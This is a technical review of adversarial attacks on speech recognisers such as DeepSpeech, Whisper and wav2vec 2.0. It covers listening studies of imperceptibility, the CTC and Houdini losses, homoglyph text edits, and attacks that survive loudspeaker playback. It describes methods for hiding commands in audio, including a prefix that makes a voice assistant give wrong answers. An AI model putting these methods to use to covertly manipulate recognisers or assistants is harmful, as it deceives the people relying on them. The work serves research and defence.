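Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, scaled the gradient down at each step wherever the noise had little room left beneath the hearing threshold. A tolerance let the noise exceed the threshold by a set number of decibels. The limit made the attack harder. After 500 steps, the word error rate against the attacker's sentence was 2% without thresholds, 11% with a tolerance of 40 dB and 138% with no tolerance. Individual attacks could still succeed with no tolerance, but they often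 needed more steps.

*Dompteur* (2021) uses the same knowledge of hearing for defence, aiming to prevent attackers from hiding changes in the inaudible part of a recording. In a listening test, successful attacks on the defended system became audible.

Louder noise can be harder to notice if the sounds in the recording mask it. When Szurley and Kolter added a masking term to their attack, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, so the noise had about 1.5 times the amplitude. But the recordings' score on PESQ, an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate speech quality, rose from 3.3 to 4.0 out of a maximum of 4.5.

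### Listening studies with unaltered controls

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and removed three who failed questions with obvious answers. They drew their test recordings from a random 100 of the 1,000 attacked examples, and compared their own attack with Carlini and Wagner's on the same target sentences. Each listener wore headphones, took part in one of three experiments and completed 20 tasks:

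- Listeners heard one recording and said whether it contained any background noise.
- They heard two versions of a recording and chose the more natural one.
- They heard two recordings and said whether they were identical.

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, put similar questions to 25 colleagues and friends, who could use headphones or loudspeakers. They too compared a masked attack with a version of Carlini and Wagner's.

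| Listeners' answer | Study | Unaltered recording | Attack without masking | Attack with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, or "clean" | Qin and colleagues | 81% | 34% | 77% |
| | Ettenhofer and colleagues | 82% | 14% | 36% |
| Identical to the original | Qin and colleagues | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| | Ettenhofer and colleagues | 90% | 0% | 44% |
| Picked out the original | Qin and colleagues | – | 82% | 66% |
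| | Ettenhofer and colleagues | – | 80% | 80% |

The column for unaltered recordings is an essential baseline. Almost one listener in five heard noise in recordings that nobody had altered, and 15% heard a difference between two copies of the same file. Without these figures, the 23% who heard noise in Qin and colleagues' masked recordings would suggest that the masking had failed.

Qin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between that 23% and the 19% for unaltered recordings, but the test could have missed a modest difference. If the listeners and tasks were divided evenly, each kind of recording received about 170 judgements, which gives the difference a standard error of more than four percentage points.

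Listeners noticed the change when they heard the two versions side by side, picking out the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a listener either hears the difference or guesses, 66% correct means hearing it in about a third of the comparisons, since $0.32+0.68/2=0.66$. By the same calculation, listeners heard the difference in 64% of comparisons for the attack without masking.

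Which result matters depends on whether the listener has the original recording. A listener can play both versions of a song if they own the original. But someone who hears a voice message once has nothing to compare it with, so Qin and colleagues consider the single-recording test the most realistic.

Ettenhofer and colleagues' masked attack was much easier to hear than Qin and colleagues'. This may be partly because Ettenhofer and colleagues attacked a different recogniser and skipped the first stage, which keeps the noise small before masking begins. Each of their percentages for single recordings comes from only about 50 judgements, but masking still clearly helped. Listeners called the masked recordings clean more than twice as often as the unmasked ones, even though the masked noise had about six times the amplitude (an average SNR of 7 dB, compared with 23 dB).

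Attacks that must survive playback in a room are harder to hide. Qin and colleagues made one that still worked about half the time after simulated echoes. Listeners reported noise in 83% of their answers about it, but in only 6% of their answers about the unaltered recordings. The figure for unaltered recordings had been 19% in the earlier experiment, and Qin and colleagues think it fell because hearing obviously noisy examples made the clean ones easier to recognise. Researchers therefore can't use a control figure from one study to replace a missing control in another.

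### Houdini's listening test

Cisse and colleagues used an ABX test, a standard check of whether people can tell two stimuli apart. A listener hears clips A and B, one original and one altered, and then a clip X that repeats one of them. The listener says which one X is, and a guess is right half the time. About 100 people took part, and each of 100 altered clips was judged by at least nine of them.

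Cisse and colleagues report that 53.73% "of the adversarial examples could be distinguished" from the originals, and that this is not significantly different from chance. Whether they are right about chance depends on what they counted to get the percentage.

If the figure is the share of correct answers, there were at least 900 answers. The standard error under guessing is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/900}$, or 1.67 percentage points, so the result is $3.73/1.67=2.2$ standard errors above chance. Guessing would produce a result that far from 50% only about one time in 40, so it is significant at the usual 5% level. If the figure is the share of clips that listeners could tell apart, there were 100 clips, the standard error is 5 points, and the result is well within what guessing would produce.

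The percentage could mean a share of clips or a share of answers. The wording literally describes a share of clips, but a share of exactly 100 clips would be a whole number, which suggests a share of answers. Even then, 2.2 is probably a little too high, because each person judged several clips and their answers were not fully independent.

The effect is small in either case. If 53.73% is the share of correct answers, listeners heard the difference in about 7% of trials and guessed in the rest. But this near-chance result applies only to noise of the strength tested. Cisse and colleagues attacked recordings at four noise limits, the largest six times the smallest, and do not state which one they used for the listening test.

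### Noise that people hear but ignore

Several studies tested whether people still understood the message. Schönherr and colleagues had 22 people transcribe original and altered recordings through headphones in a soundproofed room. The listeners' word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions, and none of them made out the hidden sentence. They made errors on both sets of recordings because the newspaper text was difficult and none of them was a native speaker.

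In a second test, 27 listeners rated the quality of altered speech, music and birdsong next to the original on a scale from 0 to 100. They usually gave the original a higher rating, even when the attack used masking. The exception was one birdsong recording, whose masked versions often scored about as well as the original. People could therefore hear the noise most of the time, although it did not affect understanding.

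*SirenAttack* (2019) reports similar results for single spoken commands. Listeners recognised 93.5% of the original clips and 92% of the altered ones, but 38.5% of the participants called the altered clips a little noisy and 10.5% called them noisy. The paper concludes that the attack is stealthy, which is true of the attacker's command, but many participants noticed the noise.

In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) asked 25 people about each of six altered recordings: first whether they heard anything abnormal, then whether they heard any words, and then which of eight phrases it contained. For five of the recordings, only one or two people chose the right phrase, while guessing would give about three. Yakura and Sakuma conclude that the examples sound like noise and are almost unnoticeable. The phrase test supports the first claim, but people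 who hear the change as noise have still noticed it.

Some attacks are not designed to go unnoticed. In *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks*, Tay, Ng and colleagues (2021) played a reversed copy of a recording over the original. When the copy was 15 dB quieter than the speech, people made errors in 10% of words, compared with 7% for clean speech, while the error rate of the recogniser DeepSpeech rose from 13% to 35%. When the copy was as loud as the speech, people's error rate reached 77%, so they also had trouble understanding the message. Only seven people transcribed the recordings, and each heard only one kind, so differences between listeners may have affected the comparison.

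Whether audible noise matters depends on the setting. In a café, an odd hiss from a loudspeaker may not bother anyone, so an attacker only needs to keep people from hearing the command. In a quiet room, the same hiss may make someone check what the voice assistant just did.

### Scores in place of listeners

Listening tests are slow and expensive, and Szurley and Kolter say that PESQ removes the need for them. Relying on automatic scores such as PESQ is safe only if they agree with listeners' judgments of attacked recordings.

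In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested how well similarity measures match what people hear in music, on an unusually large scale. They made 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips, and 200 volunteers rated how similar each pair sounded, with at least five ratings per pair. The rank correlation between scores and ratings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.18 for signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and 0.35 for the best existing measure, a distance between features from a music model. The volunteers also chose which of two altered clips sounded closer to the original. The highest correlation with these choices was 0.44, compared with 0.26 for SNR.

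These figures probably understate how well SNR ranks added noise, because the alterations included pitch shifts of up to five semitones and speed changes of up to 20%, which SNR was never meant to measure. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, compared different kinds of alteration. When the attack added noise, 30 volunteers rated the result better the quieter the noise was. When it added environmental sounds or changed features of the voice, their ratings had little to do with loudness. Overall, they rated environmental sounds better than noise.

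Liu and colleagues then trained a model on top of the music model, and it reached a correlation of 0.65 with listeners' choices. The test clips had the same six kinds of alteration as the training clips, and none came from an attack optimised against a recogniser. An attacker who optimises against a score may find changes that the score does not detect. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) reports such attacks on models that predict speech quality. In that study, 35 listeners compared 30 pairs of recordings, nine of which were identical, to test whether people could hear the changes.

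Recent attacks on speech systems still use SNR, but increasingly alongside predicted quality. Makarov and colleagues' 2025 attack on speech-denoising systems limited the added noise with both a masking threshold and a Euclidean limit. They judged its audibility by SNR and two automatic scores, POLQA for quality and another for intelligibility, without a listening test. With the Euclidean limit fixed, reducing the masking tolerance from 20 to 0 dB should have made the noise harder to hear, but the POLQA score fell from 3.19 to 2.55 and the SNR from 13 to 8 dB. Either the stricter masking setting made the noise more audible or the POLQA score was inaccurate. A listening test would have been useful here because the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

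Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, attack the recogniser Whisper by converting speech into the internal features of a speech model, changing the features, and having a second network turn them back into sound. Norms are almost useless here because the new waveform can differ from the original in every sample even if it sounds the same. Liao and colleagues therefore used three models that predict how people would rate a recording. The average scores fell only slightly, from 3.07, 3.71 and 3.76 for the originals to 2.95, 3.53 and 3.59, while Whisper's word error rate rose from 5% to 75%.

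Such predictors take only the altered recording as input, so they estimate how good it sounds rather than how closely it matches the original. A clear recording of a different speaker could receive an excellent score.

Liao and colleagues also tested ten listeners, who judged 86% of 100 pairs of original and altered recordings to be indistinguishable. Liao and colleagues don't report using identical pairs as a control. In Qin and colleagues' study, listeners called identical recordings identical 85% of the time, so the 86% could mean that the alterations were inaudible, or that Liao and colleagues' listeners were more inclined to say "the same". The ten listeners also transcribed the altered speech with a word error rate of 5.47%, which is good evidence that they could still understand the original message. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scores alone can't fully establish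 that a change is imperceptible, and they call for larger listening studies.

### Changes that a reader can see

A reader can generally spot even one altered character, so text has no equivalent of noise too quiet to hear. Researchers therefore use other measures to judge whether a change to text is small, and most of these have little to do with whether a reader would notice it.

The simplest is the number of edits. One changed word in a sentence of 20 is a small edit, but anyone who compares the two versions will see it. Without the original, the reader has to judge whether the text looks odd, and the number of edits is a poor guide to that:

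| Altered version of "turn off the kitchen light" | Character edits | Visible next to the original | Odd on its own | Same request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "turn off the kitchne light" | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| "turn on the kitchen light" | 2 | yes | no | no |
| "turn off the kitchen lamp" | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin "o" in "off" | 1 | no | no | yes |

Limiting embedding distance, the distance between the vectors of the old and new words, favours replacements that occur in similar contexts, so it may help avoid words that look out of place. But a harmless misspelling may have no vector.

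Sentence similarity compares vectors for the whole text, so it is insensitive to single changes in long texts. In a simple encoder that averages the word vectors, replacing one word moves the sentence vector by the distance between the old and new word vectors divided by the number of words in the text. The same replacement moves the sentence vector by a fifth of that distance in the five-word request and by a hundredth in a text of 100 words, although the changed word is equally visible in both.

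Both distances are meant to measure whether the meaning has survived, which is a separate requirement from whether a person would notice the change. The 2025 and 2026 papers on text attacks in the previous section mostly report measures of this kind. To find out whether a reader would suspect anything, researchers have to show people each altered text on its own, mixed in with unaltered texts, as Qin and colleagues did with sound. Zogaj and colleagues came close to this by having original and rewritten texts rated for naturalness, but they did not ask whether anyone had tampered with the text.

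Readers can see every edit except one that replaces a character with another that looks identical. A computer stores the Latin "o" as number 111 and the Cyrillic "о" as number 1086, but most fonts draw them the same way. A reader can't distinguish the two spellings of "off" even side by side, while a model with a fixed list of words may treat the altered one as unknown. The change takes about as many edits as an ordinary typing error, so only a comparison of the displayed text would show that readers can't detect it.

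The method works only if the text reaches the model as character codes, so it fails when someone retypes the sentence or reads it aloud. A program can also convert lookalike letters back before the model processes them, although it must avoid altering text that legitimately mixes alphabets.

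## Speech recognition: turning a transcript into a loss

An attacker can use the word error rate (WER) to measure how much damage a change to a recording has done, but not to choose which change to try next. Suppose a recogniser transcribes "turn off the kitchen light" correctly. In the frame where "light" begins, it gives "l" a probability of 0.70 and "n" a probability of 0.30. A little noise moves these to 0.60 and 0.40. The attack has made progress, but the transcript is the same, so the WER is still 0%. More noise moves them to 0.49 and 0.51, which changes "light" to "night" and raises the WER to 20%.

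As the noise varies, the WER changes only in jumps. Its gradient is zero between jumps and undefined at them, so it gives a gradient search no direction. Cisse and colleagues add that such scores don't decompose. The WER compares two whole texts, so it can't be calculated frame by frame and summed. Attackers therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that they expect to change with the score they care about. For classifiers, theory links the usual surrogates to accuracy, but Cisse and colleagues point out that no comparable guarantee links the usual speech loss to the WER.

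### The CTC loss

The usual speech loss is CTC, short for connectionist temporal classification. It deals with the problem that nobody has marked which frame of a recording belongs to which letter. An alignment assigns one symbol to every frame, and it belongs to a phrase if it shortens to that phrase under the usual rule (merge repeats, then delete blanks). Let $q_i(k)$ be the probability that the network gives symbol $k$ in frame $i$, and $\Pi(p)$ the set of alignments that belong to phrase $p$. Then

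$$\Pr(p)=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi(p)}\ \prod_i q_i(\pi_i), \qquad \text{CTC loss}=-\ln \Pr(p).$$

Take a recording of three frames and the phrase "on". The first frame gives "o" 0.9 and the blank 0.1. The second gives "o" 0.3, "n" 0.3 and the blank 0.4. The third gives "n" 0.8 and the blank 0.2. Five alignments produce "on":

| Alignment | Probability |
|---|---|
| o, o, n | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216 |
| o, n, n | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216 |
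| o, n, blank | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.054 |
| o, blank, n | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288 |
| blank, o, n | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.024 |

The probabilities of the alignments add up to 0.798, so the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that sum, is 0.23. Longer recordings have far too many alignments to list, but many of them share their beginnings. A program can therefore go through the frames once, keeping a running total of probability for each position in the phrase.

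Unlike the WER, this loss responds to small changes in the network's output probabilities. In the kitchen example, if all the other frames were certain, raising the probability of "n" from 0.30 to 0.40 would lower the loss for "turn off the kitchen night" from 1.20 to 0.92 without changing the transcript.

A low loss for a target phrase does not guarantee a transcript that matches it. If the loss is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the phrase has more than half of the total probability, so an exact search for the most probable phrase must return it. Greedy decoding can still miss it. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in both the blank has probability 0.6 and "a" has 0.4. Three alignments produce "a", with a total probability of 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64 and a loss of 0.45. But greedy decoding picks the blank twice and transcribes nothing.

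A transcript that matches the target exactly can have a much higher loss than one that contains a mistake. If the right symbol has a probability of 0.9 in each of 100 frames, greedy decoding produces the target phrase, yet the loss may be as high as 10.5. If 99 frames are certain and the last gives the right letter 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51, the transcript contains a mistake, yet the loss is only 0.71. In an example that Carlini and Wagner plotted, the transcript matched the target only once the loss had fallen below 10. The loss guides the search, but only decoding the result can establish success.

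### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner wanted the quietest noise $\delta$ that makes the recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe a recording $x$ as a chosen phrase $t$. The condition that the transcript equals $t$ is either true or false, so it has the same staircase problem as the WER. They replaced it with the CTC loss and solved

$$\text{minimise } \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot\text{CTC loss}(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{such that } \text{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau .$$

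The constant $c$ balances quiet noise against a low loss, and $\tau$ limits the noise's peak level relative to the speech. Whenever the search succeeded, the attack lowered $\tau$ and searched again, stopping when it found no further solution. The gradient flows back from the character probabilities through the LSTM and the conversion of sound into frequencies to the individual audio samples.

"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" tested its attack on the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded sentences. Each clip had ten randomly chosen wrong transcriptions as targets, excluding any too long for the recording. All 1,000 attacks produced exactly the target phrase, with a mean distortion of −31 dB, which puts the peak of the noise at about 1/35 of the peak of the speech.

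The 100% success rate is less informative than the distortion. The limit on the noise started high, so a difficult pair of recording and phrase resulted in louder noise rather than a failure. The 95% interval for the distortion ran from −45 dB to −15 dB, and at −15 dB the noise's peak amplitude is more than a sixth of the speech's. Qin and colleagues also made their targets easier to reach by choosing phrases about as long as the original ones. They considered it unrealistic to turn a ten-word recording into a 20-word transcript.

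Each extra character in the target increased the distortion needed by about 0.1 dB. Longer original phrases seemed to make the attack easier, and Carlini and Wagner suggest that the two effects roughly cancel, though they could not establish this statistically.

#### A loss that ignores finished characters

The CTC loss keeps rewarding improvements that the attacker no longer needs. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already writes "ABCX", only the last letter matters, but making the "A" more certain still lowers the loss. Some of the noise therefore goes to waste. Carlini and Wagner's second loss stops at the point where a character wins its frame:

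$$\ell_i=\max\Big(\max_{k\neq\pi_i} q_i(k)-q_i(\pi_i),\ 0\Big),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the symbol they want in frame $i$. If the right symbol has probability 0.4 and its strongest rival 0.5, the loss is 0.1. If the right symbol has 0.6 and the rival 0.3, the loss is zero and the search leaves the frame alone. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would penalise frames that are already right and ignore wrong ones. The order given here matches Carlini and Wagner's explanation.

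This loss needs a fixed alignment, and trying every possible alignment would take too long. They therefore ran the CTC attack first, took the alignment it produced, and searched for quieter noise that kept the same alignment. They also replaced the single constant $c$ with a separate constant for each frame, because some characters are harder to produce than others and a single constant would have to suit the hardest.

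The mean distortion fell to −38 dB, less than half the earlier amplitude. But the new loss requires each target symbol to be the most probable in its frame, which guarantees the target phrase only under greedy decoding. In the two-frame recording, for example, the blank is the most probable symbol in both frames, so the loss is zero when the target is silence. A decoder that searches over whole phrases would still find "a" more probable. Some of the 7 dB reduction may therefore come from the easier success criterion rather than a better search for perturbations.

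#### Music, silence and very fast text

Carlini and Wagner also tried targets and recordings outside ordinary speech:

| Task | Mean distortion |
|---|---|
| Speech to another phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB |
| Speech to another phrase, second loss with greedy decoding | −38 dB |
| Text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB |
| Classical music to a phrase | −20 dB |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB |

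At 50 characters per second, every frame must produce its own letter, so only one alignment is possible and the search cannot switch to an easier one. The music clips were five seconds long and contained no speech. Attacks on them ran for 20,000 steps, compared with at most 5,000 for speech.

Silence is the easiest target. Carlini and Wagner counted any run of blanks and spaces as silence, so the attacker only has to replace each frame's letter with a blank or a space. They use the ease of silencing sounds to explain why long recordings are easier to attack than short ones. In a long recording, the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit the target and keep the rest, whereas a short recording may not contain the sounds the target needs.

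Random noise too weak to change the transcript of an ordinary recording removed the target phrase from the transcripts of the quietest attacks. Attacks built to withstand random noise at −30 dB had about 10 dB more distortion, and those built to withstand MP3 compression had about 15 dB more.

### Houdini: putting the error rate back

A year earlier, Cisse and colleagues had tried to include the WER itself in the loss. Let $g(x,y)$ be the network's score for the correct transcript $y$, and $g(x,\hat y)$ its score for the transcript $\hat y$ that the decoder returns. The task loss $\ell(\hat y,y)$ is the measure that the attacker really wants to raise, here the WER. Their loss, called Houdini, is

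$$\ell_H=\Pr_{\gamma\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}\big[\,g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)<\gamma\,\big]\cdot \ell(\hat y,y),$$

where $\gamma$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The first factor depends on the margin $\delta_g=g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)$. It is a probability and can't exceed 1, so Houdini can't exceed the WER. If the attacker gets Houdini up to 17%, the WER must be at least 17%.

The bound becomes tighter as the wrong transcript's score rises further above the correct one's. Suppose the decoder outputs "turn on the kitchen light" instead of "turn off the kitchen light", a WER of 20%. If the two transcripts have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and Houdini is 10%. If the wrong transcript scores higher by 1, the probability is 0.84 and Houdini is 16.8%. If it scores higher by 3, Houdini is 19.97%.

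The probability is the area under the normal curve to the right of $\delta_g$, so its derivative is minus the height of the curve at that point. The WER factor counts as a constant, and the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_H}{\partial g(x,y)}=-\frac{e^{-\delta_g^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\ell(\hat y,y), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_H}{\partial g(x,\hat y)}=+\frac{e^{-\delta_g^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\ell(\hat y,y).$$

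A step along this gradient lowers the score of the correct transcript and raises the score of the wrong one. The gradient's size is proportional to the WER. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the input.

A good recogniser transcribes the unmodified recording correctly, so $\hat y=y$ and both the WER and the gradient are zero. Cisse and colleagues therefore supplied a wrong transcript themselves, using "Forty Two" for every recording.

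This choice removes most of what was special about the loss, because the factor meant to bring in the WER becomes the same for almost every recording. The transcript "forty two" has a WER of exactly 100% against any reference of two or more words that contains neither word. The lower bound also applies to the WER of "forty two", regardless of what the recogniser writes. If Houdini did better than the CTC loss, the reason must be mainly the other factor, which compares two transcripts.

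Houdini did better than the CTC attack when Cisse and colleagues tested both on a recogniser with seven LSTM layers, using 2,620 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. The recogniser's WER on unaltered speech was 12%. At the smallest of four noise limits, the CTC attack raised it to 20%, and Houdini raised it to 2.3 times that, or about 46%. Houdini's character error rate was 1.8 times as high as the CTC attack's. The CTC attack needed a noise limit between two and four times as large to do as much damage. The CTC attack added about 8 points to the recogniser's ordinary WER and Houdini added about 34, which is a wider gap than the ratio of 2.3 suggests.

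#### Why only similar-sounding targets worked

Houdini was much less successful when Cisse and colleagues targeted a particular phrase. If the target sounded like the original, the transcript became more like the target. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" with the target "a green thank saint frenzier", the recogniser produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". This attempt would fail under Carlini and Wagner's exact-match rule. If the target sounded very different from the original, the transcript became wrong but did not necessarily resemble the target.

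Cisse and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a similar-sounding phrase is clearly easier to reach because it shares most of its letters and their timing with the original, so only a few frames have to change. For a distant phrase, almost every frame has to change, and a gradient describes the network only near the current recording. Carlini and Wagner found that a step in the direction of the fast gradient sign method lowered the CTC loss quickly at first, but the loss levelled off well before the target appeared. They attribute this to the non-linear sound processing and the many LSTM steps.

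Houdini's formula suggests another reason. A phrase that sounds nothing like the recording starts with a probability close to zero. If the score $g$ is the logarithm of that probability, the margin is large, and even a margin of 5 multiplies the gradient by 0.000004. If $g$ is the probability itself, a small change to the input hardly affects it, so the gradient would still lower the current transcript's score but would hardly raise the target's, which fits what Cisse and colleagues saw. The CTC loss doesn't have this weakness, because its logarithm gives improbable phrases a strong gradient.

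Carlini and Wagner succeeded with arbitrary phrases, but they used a different recogniser, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the limit probably lay in Houdini's search rather than in speech recognition itself.

### Whisper and its first word

OpenAI's Whisper produces its transcript one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Each token depends on those before it, so the loss needs no alignments. The loss is usually the average of $-\ln p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$ over the tokens of the target.

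Here too, a low loss does not guarantee that the output matches the target. The loss for each token is computed as if the decoder had already produced all the earlier target tokens. Suppose a target has ten tokens, the first with probability 0.3 and the rest with 0.99. The average loss is only 0.13, but the decoder will probably begin with a different token and continue from there. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that the first token was especially hard to change, so they doubled its weight in the loss.

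A targeted attack counted as successful if Whisper wrote exactly "OK Google, browse to evil.com" and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was above 30 dB. WER was the measure for untargeted attacks. The table gives the results for the multilingual models, from smallest to largest. In the white-noise column, the noise is as strong as the speech.

| Whisper model | WER, unaltered | WER, white noise at 0 dB | WER, untargeted attack at 40 dB | Exact target | Mean SNR of targeted attacks |
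|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 82.3% | 36.6 dB |
| base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 76.5% | 35.1 dB |
| small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 52.9% | 32.0 dB |
| medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 64.7% | 29.5 dB |
| large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 82.4% | 26.6 dB |

At 40 dB the added noise has a hundredth of the amplitude of the speech, yet it did slightly more damage than white noise at full strength. Larger models resist both kinds of noise better. The targeted results show no such trend, but they come from only 17 recordings, so the difference between 52.9% and 82.4% is five recordings. The mean SNR for the two largest models is below 30 dB, which would be impossible if every success had to exceed 30 dB, so their success rates apparently include noisier attacks.

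Multilingual Whisper first detects the language, which is an ordinary classification task. Olivier and Raj attacked this step with a classification loss and measured the side effect on WER. At 45 dB, making the medium model detect the wrong language raised the WER above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian. The WER rose less for Italian and English, for which Whisper had much more training data.

*Muting Whisper* (2024) counts an attack as successful if the transcript has zero length, a criterion that requires neither a target phrase nor a reference. The paper gives the WER only for failed attacks, which is sensible because every successful attack has a WER of 100%.

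### Attacks from 2026

The most recent attacks rarely add noise tailored to a complete recording, because an attacker who wants to disturb live speech doesn't have the complete recording yet. *GhostPrefix* plays a roughly one-second sound before the speech, and the same sound has to work whatever the speaker says next. *GhostPrefix* tests 13 recognisers: versions of Whisper, versions of wav2vec 2.0 (a transformer that learns from unlabelled speech before training with the CTC loss), and two families from Meta's Omnilingual ASR.

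An attack that inserts an opening phrase succeeds if the transcript begins with "Give me a wrong answer". This happened in 92 to 100% of cases, depending on the recogniser. This criterion ignores the rest of the transcript, so the paper also removes the inserted phrase and calculates the WER of what remains against the transcript without an attack. This WER was 1 to 4% for wav2vec 2.0 and Omnilingual ASR but 10 to 21% for Whisper, so the attack on Whisper changed more than the opening.

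An attack that aims to dictate the whole transcript succeeds only if the output matches the target exactly. Success rates ranged from 84% to nearly 100%, but the paper reports them only for the eight models whose decoder produces the transcript token by token. Such a decoder can end the transcript early and omit the speech that follows. A CTC recogniser outputs probabilities for every frame, so the later speech would presumably still appear in its transcript.

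For untargeted attacks, *GhostPrefix* reports WERs between 100% and 103% for the six Whisper models, and of 151% and 181% for the two Omnilingual ASR models. According to the paper's text, the WER was measured against the correct transcript, but according to a table caption it was measured against the recogniser's own transcript before the attack. These two reference transcripts hardly differ on clear speech. The Whisper values are close to the 100% that empty transcripts would produce, but completely wrong transcripts of the right length would also produce 100%.

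*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack on live speech. The system uses a language model to predict the next words from the first seconds of speech, then generates three seconds of noise from both the speech and the prediction. Training maximises the CTC loss of the correct transcript. On wav2vec 2.0, at an SNR of 20 dB, the attack raised the WER pooled over all test recordings from 2.05% to 35.63%, while the mean WER per recording was 49.6%. The paper also plots the share of recordings whose WER exceeds each of a range of thresholds.

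The 35.63% figure applies only if the noise starts as soon as the system stops listening, but producing the noise took 0.6 seconds on average. With a half-second delay, the full attack reached a WER of 16.26% and a version without text reached 19.57%. With a one-second delay, the WERs were 18.89% and 14.52%, respectively. The predicted words may therefore help less in practice than the 35.63% figure suggests.

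Xie and colleagues also report that their attack beat one that could use the entire recording, which reached only 17.01%. An attacker with the whole recording can do everything that one with only the beginning can, so the comparison attack's search was probably weak. Their noise barely affected Whisper, whose WER stayed within about 1.5 points of its usual 4%.

Liao and colleagues' attack transferred better. They altered audio to lower the probability that the small version of Whisper assigned to the correct transcript, and the same audio raised the WER to 53% on the large version, 42% on wav2vec 2.0 and 40% on HuBERT, another CTC recogniser. Converting the speech into features and back could cause errors without any attack, so they also tested the conversion without the attack loss. The WER was then 6.6%, close to the 4.75% for unaltered recordings.

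Work on older recognisers also still uses exact targets. Dar and colleagues, who attacked DeepSpeech in 2025, count an attack as successful if the recogniser outputs the target phrase and the speaker's apparent identity changes. They report results for all 109 speakers on short commands, but for only 81 and 47 speakers on two of the longest sentences. The attack may have failed to produce those sentences from some recordings, since a short clip has too few frames for a long text.

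### Playback through a loudspeaker

A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone all alter a sound, so an attack optimised for a digital file may fail when the file is played aloud, as Carlini and Wagner's did. Cisse and colleagues had some success in 2017 when they played recordings to Google's voice recognition on an Android phone. It transcribed a sentence beginning "The fact that a man can recite a poem" as "The fact that I can rest I'm just not sure". They give a few examples but no success rate.

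Their examples also lack an important control. The attacked network takes spectrograms, which record the strength of each frequency over time, so the altered spectrogram had to be converted back to sound. A reviewer for the conference NeurIPS heard a buzzing in the audio files and suspected that this conversion caused it. Separating the effect of the conversion from that of the attack would require also playing an unaltered spectrogram converted in the same way.

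Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, combined the CTC loss with a penalty for noise above the masking threshold. The optimisation simulated more than 700 rooms, and its test for progress was an exact match in all of them. Protopopov then played each attack ten times through a real loudspeaker and counted exact matches:

| Simulated during optimisation | Weight of the masking penalty | Exact matches | WER | Hours to generate |
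|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, devices and time shifts | 0 | 0% | 44% | 1.0 |
| Rooms, devices and time shifts | 0.15 | 40% | 9% | 11.5 |
| No devices | 0.15 | 20% | 20% | 8.2 |
| No time shifts | 0.15 | 10% | 24% | 5.0 |
| No rooms | 0.15 | 0% | 87% | 1.1 |

Hiding the noise should make an attack weaker, so the improvement from the first row to the second surprised Protopopov. The improvement may have come from longer optimisation rather than the masking. The program raised the penalty only after the attack had worked in every simulated room, and the version with the higher penalty was optimised for more than ten times as many hours. Each attack was played only ten times, so 40% is four matches. The noise was also still audible. The low WER in the second row shows that many of the failures under exact match were near misses.

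*GhostPrefix* reports much higher success after playback. Its sounds imitate a phone notification or a car horn. The paper measures distortion against the ordinary sound they imitate, not against the speech. The resulting SNR was 13 to 25 dB, and listeners rated the sounds as less natural than real ones.

| Attack | Success measure | Without playback | After playback |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostPrefix*, opening phrase | Transcript begins with the phrase | 92–100% | 77–100% |
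| *GhostPrefix*, whole transcript | Exact match | 84–100% | 73–97% |
| Liao and colleagues | WER against the correct transcript | 75% | 78% |

The two *GhostPrefix* columns cover different phrases and models, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much playback reduces the attack's success. The lowest figures come from a moving car, where the background noise averaged 66 dB. In the indoor tests, the loudspeaker stood only 10 to 20 cm from the recording laptop, and the 100 playbacks per recogniser for the opening phrases were ten combinations of attack and speech, each played ten times. In a further test of Whisper with five people speaking freely, the attack still succeeded in most cases.

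In a demonstration, someone asked a voice assistant for the capital of the United States. The attack added "Give me a wrong answer" to the start of the transcript, and the assistant answered Albuquerque. The success criterion covers only the transcript, although the harm came from how the program that received it responded.

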